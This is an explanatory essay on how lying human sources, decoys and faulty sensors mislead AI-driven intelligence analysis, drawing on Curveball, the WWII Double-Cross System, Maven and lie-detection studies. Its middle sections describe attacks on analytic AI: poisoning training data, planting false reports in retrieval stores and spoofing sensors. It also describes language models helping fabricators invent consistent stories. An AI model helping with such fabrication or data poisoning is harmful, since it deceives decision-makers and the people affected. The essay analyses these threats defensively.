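# Lying human sources and misleading sensors as a threat to AI-driven intelligence analysis

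## What does AI-driven analysis take from human sources and sensors?

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into judgements that a government or military commander can act on. Some of that information comes from human sources, people who tell an intelligence service what they have seen or heard, usually through an officer who handles them. Much of the rest comes from sensors, such as cameras on satellites and drones, radars, and receivers that pick up radio traffic. The people who use the results can seldom check them at first hand. Martin's *AI and Expertise*, a paper from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes this arrangement as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over their senses, and the work of interpreting what those senses pick up, to an intelligence service.

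Intelligence services now delegate part of their analysis to analytic AI, meaning systems that sort, classify, weigh or summarise information to support a judgement or decision. These systems get all their data about the world from people and instruments. If a source has lied, or a sensor has recorded something that was not there, the system starts from false information, and so does anyone who relies on its output.

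### From collection to judgement

The CIA's public briefing *The intelligence cycle* divides the agency's work into five steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, and dissemination to the policymaker who asked the question. In an invented example of this process, a service wants to know whether a neighbouring state has moved missile launchers to a certain depot. A clerk in that state's defence ministry tells his case officer, the intelligence officer who meets him in secret, that three launchers arrived on Monday. That same week, a satellite photographs the depot.

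Processing puts both items into a form that others can use. The case officer writes up the conversation, a translator or translation program turns it into English, and someone adds a line about the clerk's position and his past record. Software corrects the photograph for haze and viewing angle and attaches a time and coordinates. Processing also loses some details. For example, the written report may not show that the clerk hesitated before he said "three".

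The photograph then goes to a classifier, a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. Its developers start with thousands of images that people have labelled with terms such as "launcher", "lorry" or "crane", and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Given the new photograph, the program returns a category and a score, such as "launcher, 0.91". The score reflects how well the image fits the patterns the program learned for that label, not the probability that a working launcher stands in the depot, so a good full-size replica might score just as high. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the United States, runs software of this kind called NGA Maven. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists finding objects faster and directing analysts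 to abnormal or significant activity among the software's benefits. Analysts are therefore less likely to look at an image in which the software finds nothing.

The clerk's report is text, so it takes a different route. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. By repeating that prediction, it can summarise, translate or answer a question. Its training ended before the clerk spoke, so it has no information about last Monday and has to be given it through retrieval. The service keeps its reports in a document store. When an analyst asks about the depot, a search program picks the few documents that best match the question and passes them with the question to the model, which composes its answer from them. Basic retrieval ranks documents by their relevance to the question, so a false report about the depot can rank as high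 as a true one.

A military decision support system joins these parts. Such systems date from the 1970s, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces how developers moved from handwritten decision rules to programs that learn patterns from data. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines current systems by six functions. The system ingests data of all kinds into a common knowledge base, generates insights for particular users, lets those users build their own displays and reports, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, shares the knowledge base with others, and connects directly to existing systems. The data include sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, weather data, briefing slides, military chat and social media.

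In the invented case, the system places the classifier's detection and the clerk's report at the same point on a map, and the language model writes, "Human and imagery reporting indicate three launchers at the depot." In a military headquarters, the process may go further. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, outlines a system that combines intercepted calls, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sourcing and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options.

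A person still makes the judgement, but the analyst sees a summary of a translation of a conversation, next to a score for a photograph. The analyst can open the originals if the system keeps links to them and there is time.

### Where false data enter, and what makes them false

False data can enter this path at three points: the training data for the classifier and the language model, the document store, and the live reports and readings that a model receives during use.

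The data can be false for three reasons. A person may lie, either as a fabricator, who presents invented information as real, or as a double agent, who appears to work for one service while another controls him. Curveball, the Iraqi defector whose invented stories about mobile weapons laboratories helped make the American case for war in 2003, was a fabricator. An enemy may deceive a sensor with a decoy, which is an object or signal made to look like something valuable or dangerous, or by spoofing, which means sending a receiver a false signal that it processes as real. A sensor may also fail by itself, so that its readings drift, stick or are off by a constant amount. Any of these causes can act at any of the entry points, as some hypothetical examples show.

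| | Training data | Document store | Live input |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A person lies** | A fabricator's old reports serve as examples of reliable reporting | The clerk's invented report turns up whenever someone asks about the depot | The clerk's invented report goes to the model for a summary on the day it arrives |
| **An enemy deceives a sensor** | Pictures of dummy launchers carry the label "launcher" | Last month's false detection lends support to this month's | A dummy stands in the depot as the satellite passes over |
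| **A sensor fails by itself** | A badly calibrated radar distorts the model's picture of normal traffic | A drifting receiver's positions become a ship's recorded history | A stuck gauge repeats yesterday's value |

The three entry points differ in how long the damage lasts. A false live input spoils the answers that use it. A false document spoils every answer that draws on it until someone removes it from the store. False training data can affect a model's output until its developers retrain or replace the model, and deleting the original file does not change what the model has already learned. The same item can pass through all three points, since a live input is later stored as a file and may eventually be used for training. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list two of these routes as separate failures: data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts what a model learns from, and feeding misleading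 inputs, such as spoofed sensor data, to a system in operation.

The cause of a false report matters because different causes call for different checks. A deceiver chooses what to falsify and when, and can adapt once he learns what the other side checks. He can also mislead a sensor that is in perfect order, so that a technician who tests it will find nothing wrong. A faulty thermometer's errors do not depend on which conclusion would help an enemy, and they do not change when engineers install a new test. Human sources can also be honestly mistaken, and their errors are then more like the thermometer's than a liar's.

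### Showing the false and hiding the true

The military strategists Bell and Whaley define deception as "the distortion of perceived reality". They hold that a deceiver can achieve it only by simulation, "showing the false", or by dissimulation, "hiding the true". They describe three variations on each and expect a real deception plan to combine several of the six. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) summarises their theory.

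Deception through either human sources or sensors can show something false or hide something real. A fabricator who invents a shipment does the first, as does an army that parks dummy launchers in a field. A double agent who reports accurately on everything except the one unit that matters does the second, as does a camouflage net. Deceivers often combine the two, because a dummy in one place draws attention away from the real launcher in another.

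Someone can hide the truth without saying anything false. Liu and colleagues give the example of a driver in Paris with three possible destinations who takes a route that makes some progress towards all of them. Every turn is real and visible, but an observer cannot tell where the car is going. They built software agents that moved this way and asked 69 people, who knew that deception was possible, to estimate the likelihood of each destination. The participants did worse with these agents than with honest ones. Waiting to see more of the route made the true destination clearer, at least in a simulation where the participants already had the full list of possible destinations.

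The two forms of deception produce opposite errors in analytic AI. Showing the false puts a record into the system that someone can later examine. Hiding the true leaves no record, so nobody reviews what a source withheld or a classifier failed to detect.

### How widely services use such systems

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, a decision support system from the American company Palantir. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, says Maven searches data from satellites, drones, other military sensors, commercial data brokers and social media for people and objects of interest. The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army formation, first tried it in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that by 2022, 20 people with Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war in 2003. This result covers only one corps and one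 kind of work, and AI may account for only part of the difference, since other things also changed in those nineteen years. The staffing figures also don't measure how often the smaller team was wrong.

Use of Maven has since grown quickly from 20,000 active users in 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the conference where Mazol spoke, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. The US Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and Poland signed a contract for it in November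 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, write that Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own decision support systems, and warn that reliance on large amounts of data makes corrupting the data a military strategy in itself.

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as machine-produced, with no human involvement. Neither Semafor nor Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reported its subject or whether it drew on human sources. Ellis also announced that analysts would have AI "coworkers" on all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. These will draft key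 judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards, and sort incoming material for human review. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said, though he also expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

The CIA's report was probably not the first of its kind in American intelligence. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* shows that by June 2025 the NGA was already circulating products that its director called "100 percent machine-generated". The agency labels them to show whether a machine interpreted the image, sent out the product, or both. The label cannot show whether the image was of a real launcher or a dummy, which the reader also needs to know.

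### What automation changes

Lies, decoys and broken instruments led analysts into bad mistakes long before they had software to help. Automation changes how widely a single false input spreads. The AI chief quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data. Staffs with separate systems may notice that their conclusions disagree, but staffs that share one knowledge base also share its errors, so their agreement proves little. If one in a thousand of Maven's 100,000 users asks a question in a given week for which the search returns the clerk's report, 100 answers will draw on that report. If some of those answers are then saved to the knowledge base as documents, a later search may return them as if they were further evidence.

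AI-driven analysis also leaves less time to catch a false report. The traditional cycle is slow partly because one step waits for another, and the wait gives contradicting information a chance to arrive. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025) proposes running collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time. This is faster, but a false report can then reach a customer before a second source has provided any information.

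Fewer people also read the original, so a problem with it is less likely to be noticed. If each reader of the clerk's full report has an independent 2 per cent chance of noticing that something is wrong, the chance that at least one of 50 readers notices is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64 per cent. With three readers it is about 6 per cent. The 2 per cent is invented, and real readers are not independent, since they share training and assumptions, so the true gap may well be smaller. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could lower the chance for each remaining reader. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that AI not only automates existing steps but also spreads the thinking across people, data, models and institutions. One danger is that nobody remains responsible for asking where a claim came from, which used to be a routine part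 of somebody's job.

AI-driven analysis also has advantages. Software can compare a new report with every earlier one in the store, which no human reader has time to do. The old way of working lost information too. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the finished document leaves out the source biases an analyst weighed and the alternative explanations he considered. Well-designed AI tools could record each of those steps and keep them searchable. The record would include provenance, meaning where each piece of information came from and who handled it. If the clerk later turns out to be a fabricator and the service issues a burn notice, an official warning to disregard reports based on his information, the record would let it find the 100 answers that used his story.

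## How do human sources deceive, and why are they believed?

### Fabricators, double agents and honest mistakes

A clerk who tells his case officer about three missile launchers could be wrong for several reasons. He may have invented the launchers because he had nothing else to offer that week. His country's security service may have caught him months ago and now be dictating his reports. Or he may have misread a delivery note and passed on the mistake in good faith. An analyst who sees only the written report reads the same sentence in each case.

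A fabricator usually works alone and knows few real secrets, so he builds his stories from rumour, published material and the questions his case officer asks. A double agent has the backing of an intelligence service, which can supply genuine secrets to pass on, authentic papers and other agents who tell the same story. An honest source has no motive to hide how he learned something, but he can be well placed and still be wrong. President George W. Bush appointed the Silberman-Robb Commission to find out why American intelligence was wrong about Iraq's weapons. *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of its report, notes that only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to destroy his chemical and biological stocks. An Iraqi general outside that circle could have sincerely told a foreign service that the stocks still existed.

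In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Thomas Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer now at the research institute RAND, lists several reasons an agent might start to fabricate: he may have lost his access to secrets, fear that the service will drop him, want more money, or be working for another service against the one that recruited him. Loss of access can make a source's record misleading. An agent may report truthfully for five years, move to a post with no secrets in it, and start inventing reports in the sixth year to keep his pay. Anyone who rates him by his record would then trust the invented reports because the earlier ones were true.

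Mulligan's list covers people a service has recruited. Someone who comes forward on his own may want something else, such as permission to stay in the country.

### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan, the Iraqi whom American intelligence called Curveball, landed in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. According to Prados's *The Record on Curveball* (2007), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, the request led to interviews with the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. Alwan told the BND that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants and that he had worked on them as a chemical engineer.

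The BND controlled access to him. It told the Americans that he would refuse to speak to them and knew no English, though he spoke to the Germans in both Arabic and English. Translators put his words into German and then into English before American analysts read them. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that handled human sources, sent almost 100 of his reports to the rest of American intelligence.

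Nobody at the DIA tried to find out whether he was telling the truth. The German refusal had made proper checking difficult, and an official of the Defense HUMINT Service told the commission that the service had seen itself as a mere "conduit" and had left validation to the analysts. Analysts can check whether a story is consistent, technically possible and plausible for someone in the source's claimed position, but it is the job of officers who run sources to check whether he held that position, what he wants, and whether another service controls him. The CIA's weapons analysts found the story credible because it was detailed, technically sound and in line with earlier reporting. A liar with some engineering knowledge can meet all of those standards, yet the analysts accepted technical plausibility in place of evidence that he had been where he claimed.

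Warnings began within months of the first reports.

| When | The warning | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The only American official to meet him before the war noticed his excellent English and an apparent hangover | The official told CIA colleagues informally; operations managers received an email about the hangover on the eve of Colin Powell's 2003 speech to the United Nations |
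| Early 2001 | The BND reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him | The CIA's own weapons analysts heard of this, but analysts at other agencies did not |
| 2001 | Images showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile plants took | Analysts set it aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service saw behaviour typical of fabricators | The same service still thought much of his reporting true, and the analysts kept their confidence |
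| Autumn 2002 | A German official said over lunch that he might be a fabricator, according to the CIA officer who was there | The officer told three offices but thought it "no big deal" |

Several of these warnings were ambiguous when they arrived. A source can drink and still tell the truth, and the BND continued to support his reporting officially. But the analysts had already vouched for the content of his reports, so they treated doubts about his behaviour as a problem for his handlers. The wall, unlike his behaviour, contradicted that content. The analysts explained it by assuming that Iraq was hiding the programme whose existence was in question.

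By 2002 the analysts also believed that other people had confirmed his story. Three more human sources had each supplied a single report of mobile weapons plants. One of them had come to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group that wanted Hussein overthrown. Soon after his first debriefing in February 2002, the CIA and a foreign service judged him a fabricator. The DIA issued a notice to that effect in May, but did not recall his report or attach the notice to it. To avoid using the report, an analyst had to remember the notice and recognise that the report was his, which the text did not always make obvious. His information began to appear in finished intelligence again in July. Another of the three, an asylum seeker, contradicted his own report in October 2003, months after the invasion.

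In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Earlier estimates had judged that Iraq could have biological weapons, but this one concluded with "high confidence" that it did. It attributed the claim about mobile plants to multiple sources, although Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on them and all other sources combined had supplied three. It also described him as credible, which apparently meant only that his descriptions were technically possible.

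That wording hid from other officials how much the estimate depended on one man. Tyler Drumheller, the head of the CIA's European division, had heard the German warning over lunch. He told the commission that he had assumed there was other reporting behind the estimate and could not imagine that Curveball was "it". James Pavitt, who ran the agency's human intelligence operations, said he had not known either. The weapons analysts did know how heavily the estimate relied on Curveball, but they had already dismissed the doubts about him.

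The two sides met on 19 December 2002. Margaret Henoch, a manager in Drumheller's division, argued that Curveball's reporting improved while he needed help settling in Germany and fell off once he had the equivalent of a green card. She added that the supposed confirmation showed only that he had been to certain places, and that some of his knowledge could have come from published material. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The official who had called the meeting considered the analyst the leading expert on the case, and his written summary played down the doubts.

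Drumheller says he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and then its director, George Tenet, the night before Powell's speech. Both men deny it. Prados adds that, by Tenet's account, the German official later denied calling Curveball a fabricator and said he had warned only that nobody could verify this single source. The commission was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but found no evidence that the CIA's leaders passed them to Powell. On 5 February 2003 Powell presented the claims about mobile plants to the Security Council. A DIA official who knew about the notice on the INC source had attended the meetings to check the speech, but had not realised that it used that source's information.

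After the invasion, Curveball's former supervisors in Baghdad told investigators that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers. He had looked at photographs of two trailers that troops found in Iraq and said that some parts were like those of his mobile plants, but investigators concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen. When the CIA first interviewed him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency recalled his reports in May, 14 months after the invasion. American officers could not have visited his old office before the war, but they had known about the wall since 2001.

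The CIA's working theory was that Alwan had lied to gain permanent asylum, which fits the timing Henoch noticed. Alwan admitted in a 2011 newspaper interview that he had made up the story, and said he had wanted to bring down Hussein's regime. He may have had both motives, although the political one puts him in a better light.

The analysts had their own reasons to believe him. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence had thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995 Iraq admitted to about thirty times as much. Analysts who had missed so much expected to find more, and the commission thought their suspicion was reasonable at first. But it criticised them for letting the suspicion harden until they treated a failed search as evidence that Iraq had hidden its weapons well. Once they reasoned that way, a search could no longer test whether the weapons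 existed.

The error also spread to subjects on which Curveball claimed no inside knowledge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, one analyst told the commission that Curveball's account of biological weapons had led the chemical weapons experts to make bolder judgements.

### The Double-Cross System

The commission found no evidence that anyone directed Curveball. German intelligence had a harder problem in the Second World War, because the British were writing the reports of nearly all its agents in Britain.

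MI5, Britain's security service, turned 120 German agents into double agents, according to Andrew's *MI5 in World War II*. From January 1941, the Twenty Committee coordinated the false information these agents sent. Its chairman, the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman, later wrote that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

The committee met every week to decide which true facts the agents could give away, because the Germans would believe an important lie only from someone with a long record of accurate reports. It also compared the agents' messages, because the Germans might stop trusting two agents who contradicted each other on an important fact, and would have been suspicious of reports that matched too closely. British codebreakers were reading German signals, so MI5 could see which reports the Germans believed and adjust the next ones.

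The most successful of these agents, Juan Pujol García, began as a fabricator. He was already deceiving the Germans on his own when MI5 took him on and gave him the code name Garbo. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, then invented a network of 28 sub-agents, some as far away as Ceylon.

In 1944 the agents had to persuade the Germans that the main invasion would come near Calais and not in Normandy. They reported a large army group, much of it fictitious, in south-east England. Fake radio traffic and dummy landing craft gave German eavesdroppers and reconnaissance crews matching evidence. On 9 June, three days after the Normandy landings, Garbo claimed that the Allies had had 75 divisions in Britain on D-Day, when they had had about 50, and argued that Normandy was a diversion. Seven German divisions that might have gone to Normandy stayed near Calais for two weeks. Nobody can say how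 much of this was due to the agents rather than the radio traffic and the dummies.

Checking the agents' reports made the deception more convincing. In Normandy, the Germans captured soldiers from units that the agents had correctly described, which gave the Germans more reason to believe in the reported units that had not yet appeared. When an analyst confirms some of the facts in a double agent's report, those may be only the facts that the other side chose to give away.

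Some Germans also had a personal interest in believing. Officers of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, owed much of their standing to the agents they ran, so they usually defended an agent who came under suspicion. Similarly, Prados notes that the CIA's weapons analysts had a stake in Curveball's claims being true because they had used them in the October 2002 estimate.

Control on this scale took unusual luck. After the fall of France in 1940, few people could travel between Britain and the Continent, so Germany had almost no independent agents whose reports it could compare with the false ones. The system could also have collapsed at once. If the Germans had discovered that the British controlled an agent, they could have inferred the opposite of what he reported, so a warning about Calais would have suggested Normandy. In May 1944 the Germans lured one of their own intelligence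 men back from Portugal. He was secretly helping the British and could have exposed the double agents, but the invasion came before his interrogators had worked out the case.

Too much suspicion can do as much damage as too much trust. The Cambridge Five were genuine Soviet agents in Britain, but their reports were so good that Moscow grew wary of them. Andrew writes that in 1943 Soviet intelligence decided the five must be part of a double-cross against it, and did not accept their reports as genuine until a few months before D-Day.

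### Fabrication with the help of AI

Until recently a fabricator needed unusual talent. He had to invent a role, keep it up through regular false reports and get past the service's checks. Mulligan argues that language models make all three tasks easier. An agent could give a model the names and structure of his office, along with his past reports, and ask for a new story that fits them. Someone with a promising job title but no secrets could obtain a whole background in the same way. Such stories would also be harder to detect, because a model can help a liar avoid the small contradictions that often give him away.

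AI-generated photographs, recordings and documents add to the problem. Mulligan writes that fabricators who could produce convincing evidence of this sort used to have an intelligence agency helping them. A good forgery was therefore a hint that the source was a double agent. Now that anyone can make one, it is much weaker evidence of who is behind a story. Mulligan notes that methods for detecting fakes are improving, but so are methods for evading detection.

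This is an argument about what is possible. Mulligan writes that agents "may already" be doing it, but he gives no example and makes few claims about current operations. He also argues that AI will make human sources more valuable, because fakes will swamp other kinds of collection. If an adversary generates ten fake telephone calls for every real one of intelligence value, only one intercepted call in eleven is genuine. A human source might know which one it is, but a dishonest source could just as easily point to a fake.

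A case that fits Mulligan's argument reached an Israeli court in February 2026. According to Ynet News' *Two brothers charged with spying for Iran*, prosecutors accuse two brothers in their twenties of posing as an intelligence soldier on the messaging app Telegram and selling an Iranian agent documents they had made with AI. OECD's *Israeli Brothers Used AI to Fabricate Military Intelligence for Iranian Agent* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the brothers used ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini and received more than 100,000 shekels in cryptocurrency.

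According to The Jewish Chronicle, the indictment says that the brothers invented a friend in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and used AI to create his photograph and official-looking proof of his job. They allegedly also used AI to research Revolutionary Guard sites in Iran, which they presented as Israeli targets. Israel National News adds that they sent an AI-generated report to "prove" that Israel caused the 2024 helicopter crash that killed Iran's president, Ebrahim Raisi, and made up a story about an Iranian citizen's part in the killing of senior commanders. The OECD entry gives a wrongful arrest as an example of the harm.

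No court has yet tested these allegations. The brothers' lawyer told The Jerusalem Post that they were patriots who had set out to trick the Iranians, which disputes their motive but accepts that they lied. According to the newspaper's account of the indictment, they also passed on some apparently real information. One brother allegedly overheard an acquaintance in the military and a senior official mention a decision to target Iranian infrastructure, and told the agent, "We received a date." A buyer who later confirmed that item would have had more reason to believe the invented material sold with it.

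The case is evidence that a hostile service's agent will pay for intelligence made with AI, but it does not establish that the AI convinced him. All Israel News reports that when he asked to see the soldier's identity card, he received a video of an unconnected Israeli and that man's driving licence, which he eventually accepted. Handlers who recruit strangers online may be fairly easy to fool by any method. The Times of Israel's *Two young men charged with spying for Iran* describes a 19-year-old who admitted dealing with an Iranian contact but said he had sold him fake intelligence. Both cases became public because Israel charged the sellers. A service that catches one of its own sources fabricating has little reason to announce it, so public cases are a poor guide to how often sources fabricate intelligence.

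### How an AI system might have handled Curveball

Any account of how modern software would have performed in 2002 is inference. A well-designed system with access to the right files might have caught the record-keeping failures. It could have sorted the reports by source and shown that about 100 of the 103 on mobile weapons plants came from one man. If the DIA had stored its notice about the INC source under the same source number as his report, the system could have displayed the warning to everyone who opened the report. The system could also have shown the German statement that Curveball spoke no English next to the American visitor's description of his excellent English.

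Basic retrieval would probably have made matters worse. Suppose an analyst asked about mobile weapons plants and the search program picked ten of the 103 reports at random. The chance that all ten came from Curveball is (93 × 92 × 91) / (103 × 102 × 101), or about 73 per cent. A language model would then summarise ten detailed reports that broadly agreed, and it could not detect that they all came from one man unless each carried a source label. The search might easily miss the notice about the INC source, since a notice about reliability need not mention weapons plants. An essay in Lawfare warns of this kind of failure, in which an AI system selects, ranks or frames information wrongly before the analyst has seen the underlying evidence.

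Such a system would probably also have repeated the analysts' central mistake of accepting a story because it was detailed and technically sound. It would have had no more access to Curveball than they did, and the same store would have contained years of American assessments that assumed Iraq was hiding weapons. It might well have flagged the wall, but the analysts knew about the wall too and explained it away. A language model that had just read those assessments could have offered the same explanation, perhaps more fluently.

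Other doubts would have been missing from an AI system's files. The German official gave his warning over lunch, and the American who met Curveball in 2000 at first passed on his impressions informally. The commission found that criticism of Curveball became less pointed when officials wrote it down and as it moved up the CIA's chain of command. A system that read only the written record would have seen a milder case against him than officials made in conversation.

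## Can people or machines tell that a source is lying?

### What people notice

Some of the earliest doubts about Curveball came from people who had seen how he behaved. Experiments suggest that such impressions are less reliable than most people think. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 research documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, after brief encounters and without equipment or special training. On average, the judges were right 54 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because typically half of the statements were lies.

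The judges tended to believe people. They recognised 61 per cent of the true statements but only 47 per cent of the lies. Their accusations were weak evidence of lying, because they also mistook 39 per cent of the true statements for lies. If one source in ten is lying, an accusation from such a judge raises the chance that a particular source is lying from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent.

Unlike these judges, a case officer may know a source for years and can check some of what he hears. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges had training or already knew the speaker, so their 54 per cent does not measure a case officer's skill. But there is little sign that experience helps people read a stranger's manner. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, pooled 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate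 than other people. Nor were confident people more accurate than hesitant ones. Bond and DePaulo later looked for unusually gifted individuals. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best score they found was about 75 per cent, no higher than the luckiest guesser in so large a group would reach.

People may look for the wrong signs of lying. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) drew on 153 samples and found that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence, which would help a fabricator who knows some engineering. Participants in the more recent *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* recognised only two of ten verbal cues that help to reveal a lie, although an earlier group had recognised six. Participants with more accurate beliefs about the cues were better at recognising truths, but no better at recognising lies.

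Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they have a strong reason to want to be believed. A genuine agent who risks prison has such a reason, so his nervousness could make him look like he is lying.

### Rare liars and false alarms

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. Its usefulness depends partly on the base rate, the share of liars among the people tested. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review for the US government, illustrates this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. The example assumes a more accurate test than the research supports. An examiner can set the test to catch most spies or to accuse few loyal employees.

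| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive** | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| **Strict** | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

On the sensitive setting, 1,606 people fail, of whom eight are spies. Failing the test therefore raises the chance that an employee is a spy from one in 1,000 to about one in 200, but investigators now have 1,598 loyal people to clear. On the strict setting, about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. The strict test still classifies more than 99.5 per cent of the workforce correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when liars are rare, because a test that passed everybody would score 99.9 per cent.

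Real polygraph tests probably do worse than this. The Council's committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies of specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Screening questions are vaguer, and the person tested may be unsure what counts as a truthful answer. Fear of an unjust accusation can produce the same bodily responses as a lie. The committee also worried about countermeasures, especially by spies with the motive and resources to learn them. It concluded that a failed screening test should at most start an investigation. The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories prompted the review, later cut its testing from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the sensitive setting, testing 2,250 loyal employees would still produce about 360 false alarms.

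When liars are common, a larger share of the people a test flags are lying. Mulligan writes that most walk-ins, people who approach a service uninvited, are deranged, fabricators, "dangles" whom another service has sent as bait, or otherwise of no use. If half of 1,000 walk-ins were lying, the same sensitive test would flag 400 liars and 80 honest people, so about 83 per cent of those flagged would be liars. Nobody outside the services knows the actual proportion of liars, and a service that misjudges it will misinterpret its test results.

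### The 98 per cent lie detector

Mulligan cites a system that separated liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy, and adds that it would doubtless do worse in the field. *Deception detection based on micro-expression and feature selection methods* (Yuan, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. One program measured facial muscle movements, gaze and head position in videos, and another looked for micro-expressions, which are involuntary facial movements so slight and brief that people hardly notice them. The researchers kept the most informative measurements and trained a classifier to sort each video as truth or lie. The classifier was 98.07 per cent accurate on one public collection of videos and 98.23 per cent accurate on another.

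Both collections are small. *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the first as 121 courtroom clips of 56 defendants and witnesses, averaging 28 seconds each. A score of 98 per cent on 121 clips means about two mistakes. The labels come from trial outcomes, but courts sometimes convict innocent people, and a guilty defendant can say many true things. The second collection has more reliable labels. In a laboratory, 80 people each recorded four 45-second videos, describing someone they liked and someone they disliked, once honestly and once pretending to feel the opposite. This is a much easier lie than keeping up an invented career through months of questioning by a foreign intelligence service.

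Both collections also contain several clips of some people. If one clip of a person is in the training data and another is in the test data, a classifier may recognise the speaker instead of the lie. In the courtroom collection, one verdict can label all of a defendant's clips, so recognising the speaker could be enough to predict the label. *Identity Unbiased Deception Detection by 2D to 3D Face Reconstruction* (Ngo, 2021) retested leading methods on a cleaned version of the courtroom clips, leaving one person out of the training data each time. The 98 per cent figures are relevant to a new source only if nobody appeared in both the training and test data.

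*Deception Detection from Five-Channel Wearable EEG on LieWaves*, a study of brain-wave recordings from 27 people, suggests how much a system's accuracy can depend on whether it was trained on the person being tested. The best system scored 99.94 per cent on new recordings of people it had trained on. Another system scored 66.70 per cent on people it had never encountered. The comparison is imperfect because the first score counts short slices of a recording and the second counts whole sessions. Even so, the researchers warn against treating the higher figure as an estimate of performance in real use.

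### Tests on new people and settings

Two recent competitions tested whether methods of detecting lies from video and audio work in settings other than those they were trained on. In 2025, teams trained their systems on courtroom and laboratory recordings, then classified recordings from elsewhere. Lin and colleagues report that the best of 21 teams scored 62.4 per cent. The next year, the organisers added game-show clips to the training data, and Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *SVC 2026* that the best of 18 teams scored 71.35 per cent. The winning system turned facial measurements into written descriptions and gave them to a language model to interpret.

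Only one team achieved a real advance on human judgement. The runner-up scored 57.62 per cent, but its F1 score, which falls when a system misses lies or makes false accusations, was only 7.69 out of 100. These two numbers imply that it correctly identified a lie in fewer than two of every 100 clips and that most of its correct answers came from calling clips truthful.

Written statements are closer to what most analytic AI receives. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, an algorithm judged 66.86 per cent of statements correctly, compared with 46.47 per cent for human judges. Language models with extra training on examples of lies also reach moderate accuracy, but *Leveraging natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model* cites evidence that the verbal signs they use are not consistent from one collection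 of texts to another. A liar's wording also changes with the subject and the occasion. Intelligence reports are harder to judge because the words are often those of a translator and a case officer.

The next table applies these results to 1,000 imaginary sources, 100 of whom are lying. The figures for the text and video systems assume that each system is as accurate on lies as on truths, which the published scores do not establish.

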